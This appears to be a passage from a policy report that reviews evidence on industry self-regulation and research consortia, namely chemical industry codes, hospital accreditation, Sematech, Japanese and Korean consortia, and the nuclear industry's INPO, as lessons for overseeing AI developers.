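American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care program in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The industry's main trade association required its members to accept codes on pollution and safety. At first the program had no explicit penalties for violations and no outside inspectors.

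Chemical firms could choose whether to join, so researchers could compare members with non-members. In 2000, King and Lenox used public records of toxic emissions from the program's early years and found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. But dirtier companies were more likely to join, and their plants may have been harder to clean up, so slower progress does not prove that the program failed.

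Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in 2013, using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. Both results depend on a statistical correction for the kinds of firm that joined, and a modest error in that correction could change either result a great deal.

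If both estimates are right, the program reduced accidents without reducing routine pollution. That would fit the example of the five plant operators in the previous section. An accident can kill a company's own workers, destroy its plant and damage every firm's reputation, whereas routine emissions mostly harm people outside the industry. Members would then have done more to prevent the harm that affected them. This is encouraging for a consortium that aims to prevent accidents.

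Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using data on American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without being explicitly threatened with punishment. Sites with a history of breaking the rules were less likely to keep it.

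That last finding complicates the idea of a shotgun behind the door, because a threat may persuade a reluctant company to sign a promise it doesn't intend to keep. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the threat from the kind of company that receives one, since regulators choose which sites to watch and a company that makes a promise under threat may already be in trouble. Still, the finding suggests that an AI agency should keep inspecting developers after they join a voluntary program.

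### Private accreditation of hospitals

Researchers can compare private and public inspectors across many American hospitals. To qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, a hospital can either pay a government-approved private accreditor or accept inspection by a state agency. About three-quarters choose accreditation. The best-known accreditor, the Joint Commission, has more than 80 percent of the market.

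*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The study covered 4.2 million admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted the results for differences between patients and between hospitals.

| | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference (95% interval) |
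|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.6) |
| Patients' rating, out of five | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 (−0.3 to −0.1) |

Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality. They set a strict threshold for significance because they were testing several outcomes at once, and the difference in deaths among medical patients did not meet it. But that difference was four deaths per thousand admissions, which would matter a great deal if real. The study is better evidence that any advantage is modest than that there is none.

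Hospitals chose how they were inspected, which makes the result harder to interpret. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34 percent of those the Joint Commission accredited. Lam and colleagues expected better-funded hospitals to seek accreditation, which would exaggerate its benefits, so the true advantage could be even smaller than the measured one.

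The study also compares private inspection with public inspection and has no group of uninspected hospitals. The two groups would look similar whether both kinds of inspector prevented many deaths or none. The comparison is useful for deciding whether government should delegate inspection to private bodies, and the result is fairly reassuring, since hospitals under private accreditors did about as well as publicly inspected ones in a system where government approves the accreditors. The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether to inspect at all.

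Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argues that researchers should look at the outcomes hospital accreditation is designed to improve, since it cannot improve every aspect of care. This is a fair objection to using patients' ratings of, say, how quiet a ward is, but a weaker one to using deaths and readmissions. If a program improves only what its inspectors check, it may just be training hospitals to pass inspections.

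Inspections do show an effect over shorter periods. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett and colleagues compared patients who entered 1,984 hospitals during a surprise inspection with those who entered in the three weeks before or after. Neither the patients nor the hospitals knew the date in advance, so the groups should have been similar. Death rates were lower during the inspections but then went back to normal, as Lam and colleagues report. Staff evidently did better while someone was watching but, like the audit teams that prepared for one inspection, did not keep it up.

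*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of the wider literature, is more favourable to accreditation. Of the 24 studies of patients' outcomes it covers, 15 reported benefits, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. This count does not reflect how large or careful each study was. Several of the favourable studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with the accreditor's standards. Well-run hospitals probably comply more closely and have fewer deaths for the same reasons, so these studies may show that accreditors can recognize good hospitals without showing that accreditation improves them.

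Evidence from hospitals is also relevant to the proposals to let AI developers choose among several private regulators. Lam and colleagues found no consistent difference between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors. Death rates among medical patients, for instance, were 10.1 and 10.3 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These results give no sign that the smaller accreditors win business by tolerating worse care, though all the accreditors could be equally lenient. The government's power to approve accreditors may also keep standards from falling.

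### From ordinary failures to catastrophes

The studies of pollution auditors, financial auditors, investment advisers and self-policing promises broadly agree that private monitoring works better when someone independent checks it and has the resources to do so. The Gujarat evidence also suggests that those being inspected should not choose or pay the inspector, although it cannot show how much this separation would help without independent checks. The hospital and peer review studies indicate that private inspectors can be useful even though they depend on the firms they inspect. In both cases, a public authority could use the inspectors' findings.

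Of these examples, Responsible Care comes closest to a consortium without outside oversight, and its record is the most disputed. None of the studies compares an industry that has a consortium under public oversight with the same industry without one.

None of these studies measures rare catastrophes either. Suppose a program halves the rate of disasters and covers half of an industry. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance level, researchers would need to observe about 49 disasters among firms outside the program and 24 among those inside it. No society would tolerate that many disasters from technologies as dangerous as the ones these bodies are designed for.

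The contrast between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry suggests that a program can reduce one kind of harm while another gets worse, so measures that reduce small failures may not prevent large ones. They are most likely to prevent a catastrophe that starts as an ordinary failure nobody corrects, such as a worn valve or an ignored alarm. They are less likely to prevent a new kind of failure that inspectors have not yet learned to look for. In Gujarat, the colleges could expose a false report by measuring the pollution again, but if an AI auditor reports that a model has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a second auditor has no comparable way to check the estimate.

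## How joint research ventures have performed

A research consortium requires more of its members than inspection against a standard does, because rivals have to lend each other engineers and share some of their secrets. The best-documented American attempt is Sematech, a consortium that chip makers formed in 1987. American companies led the world in semiconductors until the early 1980s, when they began losing the market to Japan. A Pentagon task force compared the two countries in 25 semiconductor products and processes and judged Japan ahead in 12, the United States ahead in 5, and the two level in the rest.

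### The terms of the money

Fourteen companies joined, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, and the Pentagon was to match their contributions with about $100 million a year for five years. The terms appear in GAO's *Federal Research* (1989), the first of several reports with that title from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress:

- Federal, state and local money together could cover no more than half of the research budget. An accountant had to certify the members' payments before the Pentagon released its share.
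- DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, approved the annual operating plan and had a seat on the board without a vote.
- An advisory council of five officials and seven presidential appointees was to review the goals and report to Congress each year.
- Members promised four years of full funding and had to give two years' notice before leaving.
- A private auditor checked that Sematech spent federal money as the law intended, and GAO checked the auditor.

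DARPA got its main concessions from Sematech before it paid anything. It held off signing until the consortium agreed to write clearer milestones and spend a fifth of its budget on outside projects. DARPA also managed its own semiconductor research, so it could judge the plans it was approving.

By November 1989 the advisory council had never met, because the Defense Secretary had not sent the president any names for its seven outside seats. The Pentagon had nevertheless issued the council's first annual report that May. The report, prepared by a Commerce Department official, recommended another $100 million.

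Sematech's members paid 1 percent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, 1996). A company with sales of $20 million would therefore have paid 5 percent, and one with sales of $3 billion only half a percent. Members also lent Sematech more than half of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each, to work at its site in Austin, Texas. Foreign-owned companies could not join. Sematech turned at least one away in 1988, though accounts differ on whether it was Hitachi's American subsidiary or NEC.

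### From a shared factory to better suppliers

Sematech began by building a factory, though it could not sell chips. It planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house, developing methods for producing ever finer circuits. Members could then copy these methods in their own plants.

In 1989 an internal Sematech study found that member chip makers intended to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Those suppliers might not survive on so few orders, which would leave the chip makers dependent on Japan for their tools. Sematech cut its work on production methods and began paying equipment makers to improve their machines. Irwin and Klenow cite a press report that spending on these projects rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years.

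GAO's review of Sematech's first five years, *Federal Research* (1992), criticized the consortium for not studying the suppliers' decline at the start, when it could have designed a cheaper factory. Sematech replied that a consortium has to be free to change course. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech had given up developing advanced processes to give money to equipment companies. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that critics considered the change evidence of failure, while many chip executives thought the consortium was finally on the right track.

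Helping suppliers also made it harder to keep the benefits inside the group. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with Sematech's money could, for a year, sell it only to members. But Japan was buying 42 percent of the world's chip-making equipment, and a supplier shut out of that market would fall behind. In 1991 Sematech replaced members' exclusive access with a right to order first. Nonmembers could then buy the same machines a little later without paying dues.

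Most of the ten non-members GAO interviewed said they had not joined Sematech because they were too small to afford the minimum fee. They generally reported little or no benefit from it, although five thought it was helping the industry's competitive position at least moderately.

### What caused the recovery

By 1992 Sematech was on schedule to show that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. GAO pointed out that this would match Japan, when the goal had been to lead, and that Japanese factories still produced fewer defective chips. But American companies overtook Japanese ones in world market share that year. In its final report to the Pentagon, Sematech (1997) called itself a resounding success. It gave its members' employees most of the credit for the chip makers' recovery, but took credit itself for the turnaround among equipment suppliers.

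Irwin and Klenow list other causes of the industry's recovery. The dollar had fallen sharply, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors. Timing also counts against Sematech as the main cause, since profits began to recover in 1988 and Sematech opened its factory only in November of that year. The evidence that Sematech had an effect is stronger for equipment makers. It gave them much of its money and persuaded their customers to work more closely with them. Of 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed, 23 said relations with member companies had improved.

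Sematech told the Pentagon that the government had collected $34.7 billion in taxes from member companies in return for an investment of $848 million. The $34.7 billion was all the tax the members paid, most of which they would presumably have paid without the subsidy.

### Members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow investigated whether membership changed how much companies spent on research. It could have raised spending if members committed each other to research that no company would fund alone because competitors would also benefit, or lowered it if members stopped paying separately for the same work.

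Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American firms, six of them Sematech members, to compare research spending as a share of sales between 1970 and 1993. After allowing for each firm's usual level, its age and the conditions of each year, they found that membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they calculated that members were saving about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of what the industry would otherwise have spent. They concluded that Sematech mainly reduced duplication, and that this does not justify a subsidy, because companies already have an incentive to save money.

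Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, tried to reproduce these results and found serious errors. Two sets of columns in the main table were swapped, and one estimate of Sematech's effect was a hundred times too large. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang corrected the data, added 46 firms and extended the period to 1998. The new estimates had very wide margins of error and varied a good deal with the choice of firms and years. They still tend to show a modest fall in members' spending, but are too uncertain to support a figure as definite as $300 million.

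Flamm and Wang also reject the conclusion about subsidies. A fall in spending is consistent with a joint commitment, because firms that coordinate may cut research when spillovers are low, as the two-firm model described earlier predicts. Sharing research can also raise spending. Suppose two companies each need preliminary research costing 100, followed by 50 of their own work, to make a product worth 120. Alone, each would spend 150 and lose money, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends 50 on it and 50 on its own work, and earns 120. Total research rises from nothing to 200, without any results leaking outside the venture.

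Another study, by Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan, estimated Sematech members' returns on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Members had never systematically tracked what Sematech was worth to them, so the study relied on managers' guesses and counted a benefit as zero when a company wouldn't estimate it. The three economists therefore thought their estimate was too low. But managers who had argued for joining may have guessed too high, and a sample of completed projects could miss costly failures. The study did not estimate the return to the public.

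John Horrigan studied share prices instead and found that Sematech's technical announcements raised the value of members that both made chips and built computers or other systems with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on members that only made chips. Some non-members also gained. This pattern is consistent with much of the benefit passing to chip buyers, and it is a better argument for public money than the members' own returns.

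The strongest evidence that members valued Sematech is that they paid more when the federal subsidy ended. The board voted in 1994 to do without federal money, and the last appropriation came in 1996. Like Intelsat, Sematech was founded to secure an American lead and later gave foreigners a larger part. By 1999 it had become International Sematech, and it soon had five foreign companies among its 13 members. The members' willingness to pay doesn't show that the $848 million in public money was necessary. They might have started the consortium without it, or they might have needed it only until they learned to trust each other.

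### Audits, exit and safety

GAO generally found the private auditor's work reliable, but its review of the 1990 accounts, *Federal Research* (1992), showed that at least two members had asked the government to reimburse part of their Sematech dues. Such reimbursements would have made taxpayers pay more than the half that Congress intended. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) had already advised Congress to take them into account when it set the subsidy. Sematech also did not disclose payments to a former chief operating officer, although GAO had suggested that it do so.

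Congress never specified what would justify ending Sematech's federal funding. In 1992, GAO proposed several possible tests, including parity with Japan in costs and quality, or a federal share that shrank each year. DARPA wanted to phase out the grant and fund individual projects that suited the Pentagon's needs. Sematech's officials suggested continuing the funding until one of the largest members left because it no longer benefited enough, which would have let the recipients decide. The industry eventually recovered and Sematech's board gave up the money itself, which a failing consortium would have had less reason to do.

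Sematech's purpose was to make the industry more competitive, and pressure for safer production came largely from outside. Paterson (1993) reported in *High-Risk High-Tech* that chip factories used toxic gases and solvents, and that early results from a Johns Hopkins study of IBM workers had shown a high rate of miscarriages. In 1992 campaigners persuaded Congress to set aside $10 million of Sematech's budget for research into cleaner methods. According to Paterson, the legislation required Sematech to consult environmental and labour groups about how to spend the money.

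Sematech later described similar spending targets for 1993 to 1995 as recommendations without the force of law, but reported exceeding them every year, sometimes spending more than double the target. It helped write common safety guidelines for equipment and developed a system that reused more than 90 percent of its sulfuric acid. These improvements had little effect on competition between members, since all of them could use the results. Congress had influence over Sematech because it provided funding. Once the subsidy ended, Sematech told the Pentagon that it was no longer subject to federal audits, and proposed that DARPA stay on its board as an observer.

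Sematech's work did not require its members to slow development. One aim of its 1992 plan was to shorten the time between generations of chip technology. Its history is therefore evidence that rivals can cooperate to speed up development, but it doesn't settle whether they would also cooperate to slow it.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

A later chip venture, EUV LLC, paid for research at three American national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley. By the mid-1990s the laboratories were developing a way to print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows finer circuits. When federal funding ran short, Intel led the creation of EUV LLC in 1997, with Motorola and AMD as early partners. The company agreed to pay the laboratories about $250 million over several years in return for commercial rights to the results for chip making, and its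 members got an early claim on the machines.

The members made chips, so they needed another company to build the machines. The leading candidates were Nikon and Canon of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands. Some in Congress objected to giving foreign firms technology from national laboratories. The Japanese companies stayed out. The government let ASML join after it promised to do research and manufacturing in the United States and to buy American components.

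ASML bought its main American competitor, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001 and is now the only company that sells these machines. Chips made with them reached mass production around 2019, first at Samsung and TSMC. Intel, which had led the venture, took several more years. The conditions on ASML covered where it would work and buy parts, but did nothing to keep a competing supplier in business. A government overseeing a joint AI project could likewise supervise who joins and still have little control over who ends up with the market. The venture was meant to produce better chips, and safety was not among its main aims.

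### Which Japanese consortia did better

Sematech partly imitated Japan's government-backed chip projects of the late 1970s. The economists Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara later studied many government-sponsored Japanese consortia. They counted each participant's patents in the technology a consortium was working on, before, during and after the project. Patents are an imperfect measure, but they are closer to actual results than research spending is.

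Consortia produced more when their members worked in related technologies, and so had more to learn from each other, and when they concentrated on basic research. They did somewhat worse when members competed in the same product markets, although this pattern was weaker. In an earlier paper, Branstetter and Sakakibara found that companies that often took part in consortia spent more on research and got more patents from it. Officials and companies chose who took part, so some of the difference may reflect which companies they picked.

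These findings are discouraging for a consortium to build frontier AI models. The leading developers could learn a lot from each other, but they sell nearly identical products and their work is close to market. Sematech partly avoided this problem by concentrating on equipment that all its members bought and none sold. AI developers might similarly be able to cooperate on research into testing or securing models, as long as they don't treat it as a selling point. The Japanese studies measured inventions, so they cannot show whether joint research makes a technology safer or which kind of public supervision works best.

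### National AI models

South Korea reviews the AI consortia it supports about every six months and eliminates some of them. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five consortia, each led by one company, to build large AI models that don't depend on foreign ones. The government provides computing power and other help. In January 2026 it dropped the consortia led by NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud's model had used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry decided that the model was not original enough.

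Withdrawing computing power from teams that score poorly gives officials a rule for ending support, which Congress never wrote for Sematech. It also recreates a race among the teams, because one that may lose its computing power in six months has a reason to put off safety work that won't improve its score. Japan's GENIAC programme, which the economy ministry began in 2024, subsidizes computing power for selected developers and encourages them to share what they learn. Each developer still builds its own models, so they share some knowledge but remain competitors.

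## Nuclear power: inspection by the industry's own institute

American nuclear operators cooperated because each feared the others' mistakes, whereas Sematech's members wanted to build better chips. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They acted without federal direction, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), but the presidential commission investigating the accident soon endorsed the idea. GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) recounts that the commission thought obeying the government's rules was not enough and wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

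### How INPO works

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team usually has about twenty people, including engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, and spends about two weeks on site. It watches people work and compares what it sees with INPO's performance objectives, which are broader and more demanding than federal rules but let the utility decide how to meet them. At the end, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5.

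The ratings matter because other chief executives see them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how INPO gathered the industry's leaders in a closed meeting and showed them how every utility had done. An executive with a bad rating had to face peers who would suffer if his utility's plant had an accident.

Operators also face financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, receives INPO's evaluations and can charge a badly run plant more. Federal law gives operators a further reason to watch each other. As Reddy explains, after a major accident every operator must help pay for damage beyond the responsible company's own insurance.

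INPO also accredits training programmes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, accepts this accreditation as evidence that a utility meets its training rules, and it nominates some members of the board that grants it. In Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, a former NRC official describes this as delegating some of the agency's authority. In most other areas, the two organizations work side by side:

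| | NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Legal requirements for public safety | "Excellence", above the legal minimum |
| Inspectors | Federal staff, some stationed at each plant | INPO staff and people from other utilities |
| Who sees the findings | Usually the public | The industry, NEIL and the NRC's inspectors |
| Pressure on a bad performer | Fines and shutdown orders | Other executives' disapproval, dearer insurance, loss of membership |

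Under rules the NRC adopted in 1990, its resident inspectors must read INPO's report on their plant and check that the utility has told the NRC about any serious safety problem in it. They may not keep the report or base regulatory action on it. A utility can therefore speak fairly freely to INPO, but it can't use INPO's confidentiality to hide a violation it is legally required to report.

INPO leaves lobbying to a separate trade association, which reduces one obvious conflict of interest. But INPO has sided with its members against the regulator. In the 1990s it accused NRC regional staff of intruding on plant managers' work, and the NRC's chairman asked the agency's inspector general to investigate, according to Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*.

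### Peach Bottom

Rees describes how INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric, which ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and would not listen. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out this history in a letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO's team found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. The team returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. INPO had counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance, according to a chronology by TMIA, an activist group. Pate warned the chief executive that performance would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the rods that control the nuclear reaction, Pate met privately with the top two executives. The NRC also criticized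 the plant in a June 1986 report that described sloppy work and complacency. The NRC's chairman met the chief executive in November, and INPO raised the plant's rating to 4 that month.

Late in 1986 the utility put six General Electric engineers on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep on duty and told the utility's managers. When the managers did not fix the problem, the engineers told the NRC. The agency confirmed that the behaviour was widespread, had gone on for some time and was known to supervisors (NRC 1988, Senate testimony). On 31 March 1987 it ordered the utility to shut down both reactors.

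The company's recovery plan mostly blamed the operators. A panel of five people from the industry, formed by INPO to advise on the recovery, objected that senior management was avoiding responsibility. Pate told a board committee that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but its improvements probably wouldn't last. The NRC was not satisfied. In September its chairman, Lando Zech, publicly blamed sloppy management and said the plant would not reopen soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO inspected again that month and put the plant back in the lowest category.

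In December Pate demanded to see the company's internal investigation, arguing that a safety organization had a right to the facts. The chief operating officer resisted before giving in. The file contained about seven inches of interview notes but no written analysis. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when operators played video games or had rubber-band fights.

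In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and held the company's top management responsible. He asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners, the leaders of the NRC and every member of the board. The chief executive and the president both left soon afterwards. Trout, apparently referring to this case, writes that INPO brought down a utility's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC, but Pate had asked the company to hand over the information itself.

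The NRC required changes in personnel and procedures at every level of the company before it would allow a restart, as Zech (1988) told Congress. It voted to allow the restart in April 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history.

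INPO had warned the company for more than two years before the shutdown, but the company did not change enough. INPO's inspectors had criticized the shift crews' conduct, but Pate's chronology gives no sign that they discovered the sleeping, and they raised the plant's rating less than five months before the NRC closed it. Whistleblowers took the decisive information to the NRC, which had the power to act.

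INPO probably mattered more after the shutdown. It showed the directors that the trouble started at headquarters, and they could not easily dismiss its criticism as coming from people who had never run a reactor. But the NRC reached much the same conclusion. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists corporate management's failure to find and correct the problem among the issues behind the order. INPO had already failed to force a change of leadership without an NRC order, and the NRC might have forced one without INPO, though perhaps more slowly.

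Some of Pate's advice also looks doubtful. In the letter, he recommended minimizing the use of monitors from outside the normal chain of command, arguing that they weakened managers' authority, but six such monitors had exposed the scandal.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors run better than they did in the early 1980s. In 1980 they produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year. The figure rose to about 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and has since stayed around 90 percent or higher. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO's leaders credited self-regulation when they appeared before the US oil spill commission in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

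A 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports them. According to Camacho, it modelled INPO's effects on the country's reactors and concluded that the institute's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model makes the claim plausible, but its result depends on assumptions about how plants respond to inspection. Nobody can check the result by comparing members with non-members, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO.

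After Three Mile Island, the NRC also imposed new requirements on training, control rooms and emergency planning. Operators gained experience, and the companies corrected faults in plants that had been new in the 1970s. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to earn their money in those markets. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the grouping of reactors under fewer owners were associated with about a 10 percent increase in operating performance.

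Most of the sales came after 1998, too late to explain the improvement of the previous two decades. INPO and the NRC's new rules were both there from the start, so timing alone does not separate their effects. Much of the fall in shutdowns came in the 1980s, while most of the increase in output came in the 1990s, so one cause probably does not explain both.

Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Fewer shutdowns are therefore only modest evidence that INPO can make companies do something expensive for the public's benefit. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that nuclear operators improved mainly because neither the public nor the government would let them keep operating if they had many accidents.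 According to Claims Journal (2010), the commission's co-chairman said that any similar body for oil drilling would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

The sales of reactors also help show whether AI developers could copy INPO. In the 1980s most utilities were regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors that were sold with reactors that were not. It found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures, even though the plants produced more power. Competition evidently did not ruin a safety system that already existed. But an AI developer may gain a good deal by keeping a safety method secret, while a reactor's owner gains little because one reactor's electricity is the same as another's.

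Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic. They draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, and argue that voluntary bodies can use AI companies' expertise without overburdening them. They address their recommendations to national regulators as well as to the industry's own bodies. They chose two industries where they think consortia were key to improving safety, so the comparison can suggest how such bodies succeed but not how often. Both industries also had a powerful regulator.

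### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In March 2002 workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the steel lid of its reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack for years and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

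INPO's evaluators had visited regularly and missed the corrosion. INPO later concluded that the company had drifted from maintaining high standards to justifying minimum ones, which its evaluations should detect. The NRC also missed the corrosion. Its staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the company wait until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had decided this largely to limit the company's costs. Both organizations had relied too heavily on what the company told them about its own inspections, so having two overseers gave less protection than it seemed to.

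An earlier failure at Davis-Besse showed the limits of inspecting management. In the mid-1980s, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that feeds water to the steam generators, although an NRC team had examined the plant's management in 1984. According to GAO, the NRC then replaced such reviews with inspections that examine one safety system in depth, including the hardware. INPO's reviews, like the ones the NRC replaced, concentrate on how people run a plant. An AI body that reviewed only a company's safety procedures could similarly miss a fault in the model.

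INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), was founded in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Before 2011 its members could go six years between reviews, which dealt mainly with daily operations and gave little attention to a plant's design or its preparations for a severe accident. Design and accident preparation were the critical weaknesses at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. In 2008 the owner's engineers calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far above the height the plant was designed to withstand, but the company did not act in time. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

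Even a good review of daily operations might not have prevented the Fukushima disaster. WANO also had much less power over its members than INPO. No insurer like NEIL set premiums for all of WANO's members, and a Japanese parliamentary inquiry found that the industry had captured its regulator. After the disaster, WANO widened its reviews to cover emergencies and aspects of design, and aimed to hold them every four years.

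### What the public cannot see

INPO gave GAO several reasons for keeping its evaluations secret. It said plant staff would be less candid if their words might become public, and a company facing public criticism would grow defensive and do only what the rules required. Publication would also make INPO look like a regulator, when its aim is to encourage utilities to do more than the law requires. Peach Bottom's managers were defensive even when the criticism was private, which weakens the second reason. The first is hard to dismiss, since inspectors depend on people admitting mistakes.

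INPO and the NRC both warn utilities about problems that might affect several plants, but in about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a warning because INPO had already sent one privately. In February 1990, for instance, NRC staff dropped a draft notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants after INPO reported the same problem. The public could still read each utility's report of an event, but could not learn that the NRC thought other plants might be at risk. GAO advised the NRC to publish its warnings even when INPO had already sent its own.

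Confidentiality is harder to justify for such warnings than for interviews and ratings, because a notice about a type of valve needn't embarrass anyone who spoke to an inspector. An AI body could likewise disclose a flaw that affects several models while keeping its sources confidential.

Walsh, the co-chair of a group that wanted to close a New York reactor, complained to officials that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and eliminated the public scrutiny that the law guarantees. Critical Mass, founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, obtained some of INPO's confidential findings and said they were inconsistent with the NRC's. An NRC spokesman replied that INPO lists more problems because it looks at more than safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The public could not judge who was right without the documents.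 Critical Mass also sued for INPO's reports on plant events, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential.

### The new reactor companies

All utilities that already run reactors belong to INPO, but not all companies developing new ones have joined. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics told Camacho it was too early to commit fully, because INPO's methods might not suit small reactors and the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee them. The concern about methods has some basis, because INPO developed around large conventional plants. But an accident at a start-up could still turn the public against every operator.

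The new companies have since started reactors, beginning with Antares Nuclear on 4 June, followed by Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and, on 4 July, Aalo. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) reports that all four worked under the Energy Department's authority. None of them was in INPO's supplier programme in April. By November, five new designs had sustained a chain reaction, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). The danger so far is small. The Energy Department described the Antares test as a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning that the reactor produced almost no heat, and used the same term for Valar's and Aalo's. The risk will grow if the companies move to commercial power.

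TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO on 21 July. It is not in the pilot, but joined as an operator because it is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming. It plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028, so it has accepted INPO's scrutiny well before it has a reactor to run.

The NRC plans fewer inspections at existing plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture, and says INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the agency also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July. The NRC had relied on INPO to justify an earlier cut. It increased its special inspections of plant management to ten in 1981, then reduced them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar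 work. GAO later urged the NRC to monitor INPO's evaluations more closely. According to GAO, the NRC answered that it could already accompany INPO's teams and read their reports.

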